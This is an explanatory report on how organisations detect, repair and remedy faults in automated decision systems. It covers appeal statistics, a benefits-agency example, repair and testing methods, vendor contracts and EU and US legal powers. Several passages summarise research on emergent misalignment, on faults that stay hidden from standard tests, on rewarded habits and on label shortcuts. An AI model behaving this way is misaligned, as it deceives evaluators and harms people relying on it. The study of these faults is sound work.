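The measured rate of mistakes in Meta's removals depends heavily on which content is counted. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 508 removals by Facebook and Instagram and overturned 265 of them, or 52%. Meta's estimate for all removals, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, implies that about one in ten was a mistake. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* puts wrongly removed content at under 0.1% of all content. These figures can all be correct, because the first is a share of disputed removals, the second a share of all removals, and the third a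 share of everything people post. The third is so low mainly because most posts break no rule and never come close to removal. Meta also judges its own sample, so an outside reviewer might count more mistakes.

Who brings the appeals also affects how often the Centre overturns decisions. When platforms left up posts that users had reported as hate speech, the Centre overturned 70% of the decisions it reviewed, compared with 31% for misinformation. Campaign groups, which know the rules and choose their cases, brought many of the hate-speech disputes. The 70% is strong evidence that platforms miss hateful posts that these groups can recognise, but it doesn't show how often platforms get hate-speech reports wrong overall. Estimating that would require an audit of a random sample of reports.

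### Whether the results reach the people who run the system

A platform can reverse the same mistake hundreds of times without removing its cause. In 2022 the Oversight Board ruled on a political cartoon about police violence in Colombia, a case Robertson covered in *The Meta Oversight Board says Facebook’s automated image takedowns are broken*. A moderator had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images, and Meta's software then removed matching copies automatically. According to the Board's decision, 215 users appealed and 98% of them won. Meta restored their posts one by one but left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board, so the software kept removing new copies.

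Detection and adjudication both worked in this case, since users noticed the error and reviewers agreed with them about 210 times, but nobody connected the reversals to the entry in the image bank that caused the removals. After the Board's advice, Meta built a system that flags spikes in likely mistaken removals. The Board later asked for a similar system for the symbols that Meta associates with dangerous organisations. In August 2025 Meta said it was assessing whether this was feasible, and its June 2026 update still reported no decision.

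Default decisions can't provide this kind of feedback. When a platform doesn't supply the content, the dispute body can't explain what the platform got wrong, so 72% of Appeals Centre Europe's decisions contain nothing an engineer could use to improve a classifier. Treating default decisions as corrections could make the classifier worse, since many of the platform's original decisions may have been right.

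Decisions are more useful when they include reasons. Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for trends in these decisions and use the trends to clarify policies, adjust the thresholds of automated systems or retrain moderators. They acknowledge that a platform may not have the staff, procedures and tools to do this. They don't report any case in which a platform changed its software because of an outside body's decisions.

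Some platforms say they continuously retrain their classifiers on human reviewers' decisions, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). The Board, which brings together the national regulators, doesn't evaluate how widely platforms do this or whether it works. It's also unclear whether the reviewers' decisions include successful appeals.

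Appeal results can also influence platforms indirectly, through regulators. In *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, Hughes (2026), who runs Appeals Centre Europe and was the Oversight Board's founding director, argues that many decisions taken together reveal recurring faults that no single dispute would. For example, the disputes brought by digiQ, a Slovak organisation, mostly concerned hate speech in Slovak that platforms' automated filters had missed or that platforms had never assessed. The Centre overturned the platform in 84% of those it reviewed. Engineers could therefore start by checking how well the filters work in Slovak. The Centre sent the findings to the Board for Digital Services in 2026. Article 35 of the DSA requires very large platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way to do so. But a platform could remove every post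 that digiQ complained about without changing its Slovak filter.

The benefits agency could show the vendor more directly what to fix by attaching the log entry and a short reason to every reversal. If 30 of the month's 59 successful appeals concern earnings that the system averaged over three months instead of the twelve the regulations require, the vendor knows which setting to check.

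## Why relabelling outputs does not correct a system, and what does

Until the vendor changes the setting that averages earnings over three months, each successful appeal about it fixes only one claim, and the next claimant with irregular earnings may get the same wrong refusal. The reviewer may also *relabel* the case by marking the refusal as wrong and recording the right answer. Relabelling alone doesn't correct the system, though the relabelled cases can help somebody do so.

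### What overrides leave behind

The agency's monitor flags 160 of the 200 wrong decisions each month. Reviewers fix 80% of those, or 128, so 72 wrong decisions stand. If the vendor removes half of the errors at their source, and the monitor and reviewers perform as before, the monitor flags 80 of the remaining 100 wrong decisions. Reviewers fix 64 of those, so 36 stand.

| Situation | Wrong decisions a month | Reviewers fix | Left standing | Left standing in a year |
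|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 200 | 128 | 72 | 864 |
| Reviewers recognise every flagged error | 200 | 160 | 40 | 480 |
| Vendor halves the errors | 100 | 64 | 36 | 432 |
| Vendor halves the errors but adds 40 that the monitor misses | 140 | 64 | 76 | 912 |

Even perfect reviewers would achieve less than the vendor's repair, because they never see the 40 errors that the monitor doesn't flag. They would also have to read 650 alerts every month.

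The last row shows how a correction can backfire. The agency tuned its monitor to the errors it knew about, so the monitor may miss a new kind entirely. If it does, 36 new errors a month are enough to cancel the benefit of the repair. It would take 100 if the monitor and reviewers caught new errors as well as they catch the old ones.

### When relabelled cases improve a system

Relabelled cases in the agency's database affect the model only if someone adds them to its training data or changes a rule because of them. A rule change needs fewer cases. Thirty reversals may be enough to point an engineer to a wrong setting, whereas thirty extra examples would hardly affect a model trained on 200,000 past claims.

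Retraining on the reversed refusals could also teach the model to pay people with high recent earnings in general, including those who don't qualify. This could happen if the software gives the model a three-month average instead of the twelve-month figure that the regulations require.

The relabelled cases also have to resemble the claims the system will decide. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined a model that the city of Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. The city trained it on past investigations, using labels that it admitted were open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", but caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people on welfare under the manual process. In a live pilot the model flagged too many people, which Lighthouse Reports found unsurprising given this mismatch.

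The agency's reviewed alerts have a similar flaw. Reviewers mark 128 of 650 alerts as wrong decisions, or about one in five, while only one in fifty of all decisions is wrong. The vendor can correct for this by adding cases from the agency's random audits or by weighting the cases to match the real proportions.

A label also can't help correct the model if it only repeats the model's own answer. Suppose the vendor treats every decision that nobody reversed as correct. The 72 wrong decisions that stood then go back into training as correct answers. If most of them concern irregular earnings, retraining will reinforce the mistake. To avoid this, the agency can have officials decide a sample of claims before they see the model's answer.

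OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case of a model's outputs feeding back into training. While training an optional "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT, the company unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in responses with and without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI explains that reusing a model's outputs as training examples can reinforce such a habit, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the training examples for GPT-5.5.

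Even correct labels can mislead a model if something else in the training data gives the answer away. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, trained three language models on multiple-choice questions in which the tag "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the correct option. When they moved the tag to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Replacing "Reward" with a nonsense word had the same effect, and telling two of the models to ignore the tag barely helped. Without tags, the models still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly, so an ordinary test would have missed the problem.

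The agency's relabelled files could easily contain such a tag, for example a priority flag that reviewers set only when they reverse a refusal. Jia and Wu suggest looking for the fields that best predict the right answer, then testing the system with those fields moved or removed. Their models were small and their tags artificial, so it isn't known how often this happens in practice. In a separate experiment, a model trained with tags that were right half the time followed misleading tags on 5% of questions, compared with 95% for a model whose training tags were always right.

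### The range of possible changes

The table lists possible changes roughly in order of how much they affect, from one output to the whole system. The times are rough estimates for an organisation that already knows the cause and has the access needed to make the change. Legal authority to order each change is a separate matter.

| Change | What it fixes | Access needed | Time | Usual side effects |
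|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override | One output | The caseworker's screen | Minutes | The same error recurs; reviewers reverse some correct decisions |
| Data record | Later decisions that read the record, such as one with a duplicate payment | The database that holds it | Minutes to days | Other systems keep the old copy; evidence disappears unless someone saves the old version |
| Threshold or rule | Every claim that the setting affects | The system's configuration | Hours to weeks | A lower payment threshold trades wrong refusals for overpayments |
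| System prompt | A language model's behaviour in all conversations | The developer's instructions | Hours to days | Worse results on other tasks; the model may not always comply |
| Filter or tool permission | A class of inputs, outputs or actions | The software around the model | Hours to weeks | Blocks legitimate work; the system may reach the same result another way |
| Rollback | Faults that a recent update introduced | A saved earlier version and control over which version runs | Minutes to days | Old faults return, including security flaws |
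| Fine-tuning | A pattern of errors that examples can show | The model's weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Days to weeks | Behaviour changes outside the examples |
| Retraining | Faults in the training data or objective | Training data, code and computing power | Weeks to months | New errors in unexpected places; every earlier test needs repeating |
| Redesign of the surrounding work | Faults in forms, handovers or how staff use the output | Control over procedures and staffing | Weeks to months | Extra work; confusion during the change |
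| Restriction of use | Failures in one group of cases or one purpose | Control over which cases reach the system | Hours to weeks | Staff take on more cases; that group may wait longer |
| Withdrawal | All failures of this system | Control over whether it runs | Hours with a fallback, months without | The old process returns with its own errors |

An override is there only for comparison. A corrected data record can do a little more, because it also affects the claimant's later decisions.

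Finding the cause of a failure can take longer than fixing it. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning, a change it reversed on 7 April. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, which it fixed on 10 April. On 16 April it added an instruction to write less, which it removed on 20 April. Two of the repairs mainly restored an earlier setting or instruction. But the changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general decline. Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback.

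A repair that relies on every user to act will usually leave most users with the fault. Before restoring the higher default, Anthropic had tried to make the setting more visible so that people could change it themselves, but most kept the lower default.

An organisation often needs a quick, narrow change while it prepares a better one. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding agent, to suppress the habit.

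At the benefits agency, the quick change could be to send all claims with irregular earnings to staff. At the earlier rates, the model gets 110 of those 1,000 claims wrong each month, and 90 of the other 9,000. If staff get 3% of the irregular claims wrong, the monthly total falls from 200 errors to 120. At half an hour per claim, staff would spend 500 hours a month on this work, so the agency has a good reason to keep pressing the vendor for a repair.

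Before withdrawing a system, an organisation should measure how well the alternative works, because switching off a model removes its errors but may leave the people affected no better off. In Amsterdam's manual process, for example, women were more likely than men to face an unjustified investigation.

### Side effects of narrow repairs to language models

If the agency lowers its payment threshold from 0.60 to 0.55, an engineer can list every past claim whose result would change. The effects of repairing a language model are harder to contain, because the same model answers questions on many subjects.

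A change to the system prompt is the easiest repair to make and to undo. Anthropic instructed Claude Code to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The instruction passed several weeks of internal tests. After complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for two models. Anthropic concluded that the instruction, together with other prompt changes, had made the agent write worse code.

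Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of examples, can change the model's behaviour far beyond those examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that it occurs across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and that its cause is still disputed. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) describes a similar effect on political views, in which training a model in one narrow stance can shift its ideology more broadly.

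A benefits agency is unlikely to train a model on insecure code, but harmless-looking data can have the same effect. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, then asked it unrelated questions. After training on mildly wrong mathematics, 4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with over 60% after training on the most badly wrong mathematics.

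They also trained the model on single false facts, each about one of 12 recent events for which it strongly favoured the true outcome. Afterwards the model always asserted the false version. But measurements of its internal activity showed that for some facts it still represented the true version as true, and in those cases it generally misbehaved more (the correlation was 0.96 on one set of test questions and 0.77 on another). For 11 of the 12 facts, the model misbehaved less if the training data came from a coherent story in which the false fact was true than if it came from instructions to assert it. A standard safety filter flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false-fact datasets, so screening the data for harmful content would not have given a warning.

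This could affect ordinary corrections, because a new rule also contradicts what a model learned earlier. If gifts from relatives stopped counting as income in January, a model trained on years of older guidance might treat the new rule as false. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish such an update from a falsehood. When they trained against the model's beliefs, they used only false facts, so the risk for true updates is plausible but nobody has demonstrated it yet.

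Reversing the damage is also difficult. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised a model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty while it ran lowered that share only to 20.8–24.2%.

*Model editing* is meant to replace individual facts without retraining the whole model. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six editing methods to correct a model's wrong answers. The average success rate was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier tests, which fed the model the correct words as it wrote and cut off its answer at the length of the right one. When Yang and colleagues let edited models finish their answers, some repeated the correct name over and over, and others added something false after the right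 answer.

Edits also interfere with each other. After Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits, the average success rate was about 10%, and the best method reached 40.5%. The edits also disturbed unrelated knowledge, which scored an average of 21% on a scale where 100% means no disturbance. With one method, the first 20 edits deteriorated sharply as 80 more were added. The models tested had 7 or 8 billion parameters and are small and old by current standards, so the exact rates may not apply to newer ones. The criticism of the earlier tests still holds, because real users don't supply the correct answer in advance.

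*Unlearning* is meant to remove knowledge from a model, such as a claimant's personal data. Its appeal is that it can be much faster than retraining. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a 2023 research competition counted a method as efficient if it took less than 20% of the time needed to retrain.

But knowledge that seems to be gone may still be accessible through a different question. For example, a model may fail to give Tom Cruise's nationality but still name the continent his country is in. In *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy fell on several forms of question about the same kind of knowledge. One unlearning method cut accuracy by 63.5% on questions that linked facts in a chain, but by only 27.6% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a consequence that didn't hold.

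The knowledge can also return later. In *DurableUn* (2026), 50 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data partly undid three unlearning methods, and *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) cites work in which a single step was enough. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) found that one method seemed to achieve near-perfect forgetting only because the model had become almost useless.

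Facts that change often, such as benefit rates, are therefore safer kept outside the model, in a database or document that the system reads each time it answers. An official can then correct the entry and check every answer that depends on it. The model may still misread the entry, but correcting it no longer risks changing the model's answers to other questions.

### How to verify a fix

The vendor should start by reproducing the failure. For claim 88213, it runs model 2.7.1 on the file version and settings from March and checks that the score is again 0.58. It then changes only the averaging period. If the score rises above 0.60, the vendor has good evidence that the setting caused the refusal.

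If the vendor can't reproduce a failure, passing a test after the repair is little evidence that the repair worked. Anthropic's reasoning bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most sessions. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test missed the bug, and Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

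Testing a fix for an intermittent failure requires repeated runs. If a language model gets a question wrong one time in ten, it has a 59% chance of answering correctly five times in a row even if nobody has fixed anything. It takes 29 correct answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

#### Unseen variants

A repair that works on claim 88213 may not work on the next seasonal worker's claim. The vendor therefore needs to test the repair on cases that nobody used while designing it, such as claims from people with weekly pay, two employers or a gap in their earnings.

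A model can also pass a standard test and still have the fault. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the usual test questions, but 22.3% of the time when asked to format its answers as Python code. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%.

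Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The repaired models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained signs of code. A vendor that repairs a model trained on bad data should therefore also test it with prompts that resemble that data.

#### Regression tests

A *regression test* checks whether a change has broken something that used to work. Suppose the vendor reruns 3,000 audited claims through the repaired system, which gets 30 wrong, compared with 60 for the old version. That drop of 30 might combine 42 errors fixed with 12 new ones, which the vendor can find only by comparing the results claim by claim. If ten of the new errors concern people with weekly pay, the vendor has found another fault before it affects claimants.

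Amsterdam's experience shows why the comparison should cover groups that the repair wasn't meant to affect. In tests of the city's first model, people with non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as others to be wrongly flagged. The city changed the weights of its training cases, and most of that difference disappeared. But among people who had done nothing wrong, the gap in flagging rates between full-time parents and others grew.

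The city then used the repaired model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. Dutch nationals were now more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a problem. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold could have reduced the number of wrong flags, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. The city shelved the system in November 2023.

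#### Gradual release

Amsterdam's pilot detected the problem, but every applicant during those three months was exposed to it. The benefits agency could limit the harm by sending a random 10% of claims to the new version. If that version unexpectedly got 4% of claims wrong, it would make 40 wrong decisions a month instead of 400. However, measuring its error rate would take longer. If the new version halved the error rate, the agency would expect to find about six errors in 300 audited claims from the old version and three in 300 from the new one, which is too small a difference to be conclusive.

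For yes-or-no decisions, the agency can get a clearer answer by running both versions on every claim while acting only on the old one's decisions. Suppose they disagree on 150 of 10,000 claims. Officials need to check only those 150 to compare the versions, because wherever the two agree, they are both right or both wrong. If the new version is right on 125 of those claims and the old one on 25, the new version makes 100 fewer errors. This method can't show how many errors the two versions share or how staff will respond to the new one, so the agency still needs to release it gradually and audit it afterwards.

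After its 2026 faults, Anthropic added similar precautions. It now tests each change to Claude Code's system prompt on a broad set of tasks for each model. For changes that might reduce quality, it has promised gradual releases and "soak periods", during which a change runs for a while before it is released more widely.

#### A threshold set in advance

Before the release, the agency should write down which result will count as success and which will trigger a rollback. It might keep the new version if errors stay below 1.5% over six months of audits and no group's error rate rises by more than one percentage point.

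Without such a rule, ordinary variation can look like an improvement. The agency expects six errors in its 300 monthly audits, but in some months it will find ten or eleven by chance. If the vendor changes the model after one of those months, the count will probably fall towards six even if the change did nothing. Comparing several months before the change with several months after it is much safer than comparing the worst month with the next.

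The agency also has to count failures the same way before and after the repair. If it counted 60 wrong refusals as 60 incidents before the repair and another 60 as a single incident afterwards, it would report a 98% drop in incidents although the number of wrong refusals had not changed.

### Remedy for people already harmed

Correcting the averaging period helps future claimants, but people wrongly refused under the old setting are still owed money. Suppose the fault caused 60 wrong refusals a month for 14 months, or 840 in all. If one in five of those people (168) appealed and won, the other 672 are still unpaid.

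The agency can find the others by searching its logs for refusals under the old setting and recalculating each claim. If it keeps logs for only six months, the search will cover 360 of the 840, and the agency will have to look for the rest in older payment files. It also has to correct copies of the decision elsewhere, such as on the fraud team's list.

Australia's attempt to compensate job seekers shows how difficult this can be. Its Targeted Compliance Framework requires people to look for work and attend appointments in return for income support. iTnews' *Job seekers had payments cancelled unlawfully by gov IT system* reports that a change in the law in 2022 gave officials more discretion over whether to cut off a payment, but the largely automated system wasn't updated for more than two years. IDM's *Automated Decisions Breached Law for Thousands* reports that the employment department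 paused the cancellations in July 2024. The pause protected other job seekers but didn't compensate anyone.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that the government unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people. Each cancellation cost the person four weeks of income support and meant they had to apply again. By 1 December 2025, almost 17 months after the pause, the department had recommended compensation in 651 cases and paid 604 people a total of A$872,964, or about A$1,445 each.

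The Ombudsman found this remedy neither fair nor reasonable. People who wanted to claim more had to make extensive efforts to retrieve old information, even though the government had made the mistake. Many were poorly placed to do so. About 24% had at least one recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with literacy. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. Of the roughly 313 people for whom the department had not recommended compensation, only 54 had sent in more information for a second review.

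The Ombudsman recommended that the department explain the error and the compensation process in plain language and consider all available relevant information. Before deciding on compensation, the department should invite people to describe their losses and help them do so. It should also consider non-financial harm.

The benefits agency could apply this by automatically paying arrears to everyone the recalculation shows was eligible. It could then write to those people, including the 168 who had already won their appeals, and offer help with claims for further losses such as late-payment charges. The recalculation may also show that some people were overpaid under the old setting. The agency should decide beforehand whether to ask for that money back, because people who fear a debt may not come forward.

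If losses are small and similar, compensating everyone may be simpler than assessing each case. For example, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers on 23 April 2026 without asking them to prove a loss. A flat payment would be a poor remedy for a claimant who was evicted after an agency wrongly refused their claim. The agency would have to assess that loss individually.

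## Who has the power to change or stop a system

Correcting a system requires access to the faulty part and permission to change it. Most of the people who notice faults at the benefits agency have neither, and everyone with that access and permission works for an outside company.

### Who can make which change

Suppose the vendor's next release reads payslips with a general-purpose language model rented from an outside supplier. The supplier updates the model, and it starts to count a payment twice whenever a payslip runs over two pages. A caseworker spots the doubled payment on one claim.

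| Who | What they see of the fault | What they can change | What is out of their reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | One claim with a doubled payment | The result of that claim | The next claim |
| Agency's management | A cluster of overrides, if somebody counts them | Which claims go to the system, and whether the agency uses it at all | The software |
| Vendor (the provider) | Its own tests and whatever the agency reports | Prompts, settings and checks around the model, and which model it rents | The rented model itself |
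| Model supplier | Use by thousands of customers, mostly without the right answers | The model, and how long old versions stay available | What the vendor does with the output |
| Regulator | Complaints, incident reports and files it demands | Whether the system may stay on the market | Carrying out the repair |
| Court | The case in front of it | The decision, and sometimes the legal basis of the whole scheme | Cases that nobody brings |

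The caseworker has the best evidence of the system's errors but the least power to correct them. Managers can send every two-page payslip to staff the same afternoon, but only if they learn what the caseworker observed. The vendor could add a check for duplicate payments. The supplier could repair the model, but it has no contract with the agency and has never seen a benefits claim.

The chain can also include infrastructure companies. When a fault affected its API, ChatGPT and Codex in July 2026, OpenAI had to arrange a mitigation with an infrastructure company it did not name. BTW Media concluded that contractual responsibility and technical control can lie with different firms. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI wants governments to require developers, companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. That division of duties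 is sensible for security, but it doesn't help with the doubled payment, because the organisation that controls the model doesn't know about the fault.

Courts can stop a system outright, but they are slow. Campaigners sued over SyRI, software that searched linked Dutch government records for likely benefit fraud. Almost two years later, in February 2020, a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, and the government stopped using the software.

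### What a contract can supply

The delays at each step add up. Suppose the doubled payments cause 60 wrong refusals a month, or two a day. The team leader passes on caseworkers' reports monthly, the vendor takes six weeks to reproduce the fault, and it releases updates once a quarter. In the worst case, the repair arrives after 162 days and 324 wrong refusals. Suppose instead that the agency reports the fault within two days, and its contract gives the vendor ten days to reproduce it and 30 to repair it. The repair then arrives after 42 days and 84 wrong refusals.

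The agency has to obtain such terms before it signs, while it can still choose another vendor. The table gives some sample wording.

| Term | Sample wording | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | The agency and its auditors may see logs, test results and the change history, and may run their own test claims. | The agency can prove that decisions are wrong but not why. |
| Version pinning | The vendor keeps the agency on a named version of the system and the rented model until the agency accepts a new one. Urgent security fixes are exempt. | The model changes overnight, and earlier tests no longer apply. |
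| Notice of changes | The vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change that could affect decisions, and runs the old and new versions side by side during that time. | The agency learns of a change from its complaints. |
| Repair deadlines | The vendor reproduces a reported fault within ten days and repairs it within 30. Until then it pays for the staff who handle the affected claims. | The repair waits for the next convenient release. |
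| Exit | The agency may leave without penalty after a missed deadline, takes its data and decision records with it, and may use the system for six more months. | The agency keeps a faulty system because it has no replacement. |

The period when both versions run side by side matters more than the length of the notice, because checking the claims on which they disagree can reveal a rise in errors months sooner than random audits would.

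Making the vendor pay for staff time gives it a financial reason to repair the model promptly. Handling all claims with irregular earnings without the model takes agency staff 500 hours a month. At €40 an hour, a vendor that delayed the repair would owe €20,000 a month.

Pinning preserves old faults along with old behaviour, and it covers only what the contract names. In July 2025 a faulty code change on OpenAI's servers lowered the success rate of requests to one model for about 20 minutes and increased errors in ChatGPT search for about 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search*. The company rolled the change back. Pinning the model version would not have protected a customer, because the fault was in the systems around the model.

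A vendor's promises also depend on its own supplier's terms. If the supplier retires old models on 30 days' notice, the vendor can't be sure of giving its customers 60. Article 25(4) of the AI Act addresses part of this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs. It exempts suppliers of most free and open-source components. A small vendor negotiating with one of the largest AI companies may still have to accept standard terms, so its best protection is often the ability to switch to another model.

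### Authority and duties under the AI Act

The EU AI Act separates the power to stop a system from the duty to repair it. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that the people overseeing it can disregard, override or reverse an output. They must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An agency that disciplined staff for pressing the stop button would fail this second duty. Both articles apply to public benefits systems from December 2027.

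If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 26 also requires it to inform the provider and the regulator and suspend use. But the article does not give the deployer a right to have the system repaired.

The agency would take a risk by repairing the system itself. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all the provider's duties. A change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance with the Act and the provider's original assessment didn't foresee it. The agency should therefore ask the vendor to list in that assessment which settings customers may adjust and within what limits. If the list covers payment thresholds from 0.50 to 0.70, the agency can move the threshold from 0.60 to 0.55 without becoming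 a provider.

#### The provider's duty to correct

Article 20 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies when a provider considers, or has reason to consider, that its high-risk system doesn't comply with the Act. The provider must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, and must inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also immediately investigate the causes with the deployer who reported the problem, and inform the regulator.

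Article 20 requires the vendor to act only when the system does not conform. If the vendor declared an accuracy of 98% and the model is wrong 2% of the time, the vendor can argue that the system conforms and that it has no duty to act. A narrower finding would be harder to dismiss, such as an 11% error rate among people with irregular earnings that the vendor never disclosed.

#### Preserving the evidence

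A quick repair can destroy evidence of what went wrong. After a provider reports a serious incident, Article 73(6) of the EU AI Act requires it to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The Commission's draft guidance repeats this restriction, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

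The paragraph requires the provider to inform the authorities first, but not to wait for their permission. Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report. If a wrong refusal amounts to a serious incident because it breached fundamental-rights law, the vendor could save a copy of the model, settings and logs in the morning, notify the regulator at noon and change the averaging period in the afternoon. The agency can take claims away from the system at any time because doing so doesn't change the system.

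#### Orders from the authorities

If the provider doesn't act, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that checks products on sale, can intervene. Under Article 79, an authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the authority finds a breach of the Act, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. "Operator" includes deployers as well as providers, so an order could also go to the agency (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 79*).

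If an operator misses the deadline, the authority takes provisional measures, which can include banning the system from the national market. The authority must tell the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for a banned practice, the measure counts as justified. The operator must also correct every affected system it has made available in the EU, so a problem that a caseworker notices at one agency could lead to repairs at twenty others.

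The 15 days start only after the authority has finished its evaluation, and the article sets no deadline for that. At two wrong refusals a day, a six-month evaluation would allow more wrong refusals than the whole slow chain of reports and releases described above. It's too early to say how authorities will use these powers, because they have had them only since August 2026 and there are few duties they could find breached until the high-risk requirements apply.

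Article 82 lets an authority require measures against a system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. A vendor could not avoid these measures just by showing that the system meets its declared accuracy.

The European Commission holds this power over the rented language model. Under *Article 93*, it can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. If the vendor thinks its supplier has broken the rules, it can complain through a channel the Commission opened for downstream providers on 31 July 2026. The agency, which is only a deployer, could complain to its national authority instead. A model that misreads two-page payslips probably breaks none of the rules for general-purpose models, so the vendor's contract with its supplier will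 matter more for ordinary faults.

### Recalls, change plans and deletion orders in the United States

American regulators have used comparable powers for longer, though for narrower purposes.

| Power | What triggers it | What it can compel | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle recall | A safety defect, or a breach of a safety standard | Notice to owners and a free repair, replacement or refund | Roughly 1,000 recalls a year, nearly all started by manufacturers |
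| Predetermined change control plan for a medical device | The manufacturer's wish to update its device later | No repair, but the manufacturer must test planned changes as it promised | A minority of the more than 1,000 authorised AI devices |
| Model deletion order | Unfair or deceptive conduct, usually in collecting data | Deletion of the data and of models built with it | About ten cases between 2019 and 2024, mostly settlements |

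The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall but seldom has to. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it within five working days, and most manufacturers prefer a voluntary recall to a public dispute. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the checks on whether drivers using its Autopilot software were paying attention. The company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but sent out a software update.

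In April 2024, after crashes in cars that already had the update, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Few of the other powers described here include such a check, but an AI regulator would need one because repairs to AI systems often fail or cause new faults. Software recalls also reach more cars than mechanical ones, because many owners never bring their cars in for repair, whereas a company can update a whole fleet remotely, as Waymo did after its school-bus failures.

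Approval rules can discourage repairs. If every update to a medical device needs a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer may leave a known weakness alone. Since the law changed in December 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a *predetermined change control plan* with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that detects brain haemorrhages might plan to retrain it for new scanners, on condition that it still finds at least 95% of the haemorrhages in a fixed test set. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release that update without a new application. It would still need one to make the software detect another kind of stroke.

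The plan lets the manufacturer repair the software but doesn't require it to. If the software gets worse and the manufacturer does nothing, the FDA has to rely on its other powers, including mandatory recalls, which it rarely uses. The AI Act also allows for planned changes to learning systems. If the provider documented the changes in its first assessment, they don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

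The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone furthest. In 2021 it made Everalbum, the developer of a photo app, delete facial recognition models built with its users' pictures. The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid is the closest to a failure of oversight. Rite Aid's facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and staff followed some of them around, searched them or called the police. A settlement announced in December 2023 bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company must also delete the images and any algorithms built with them, and tell third parties to do the same.

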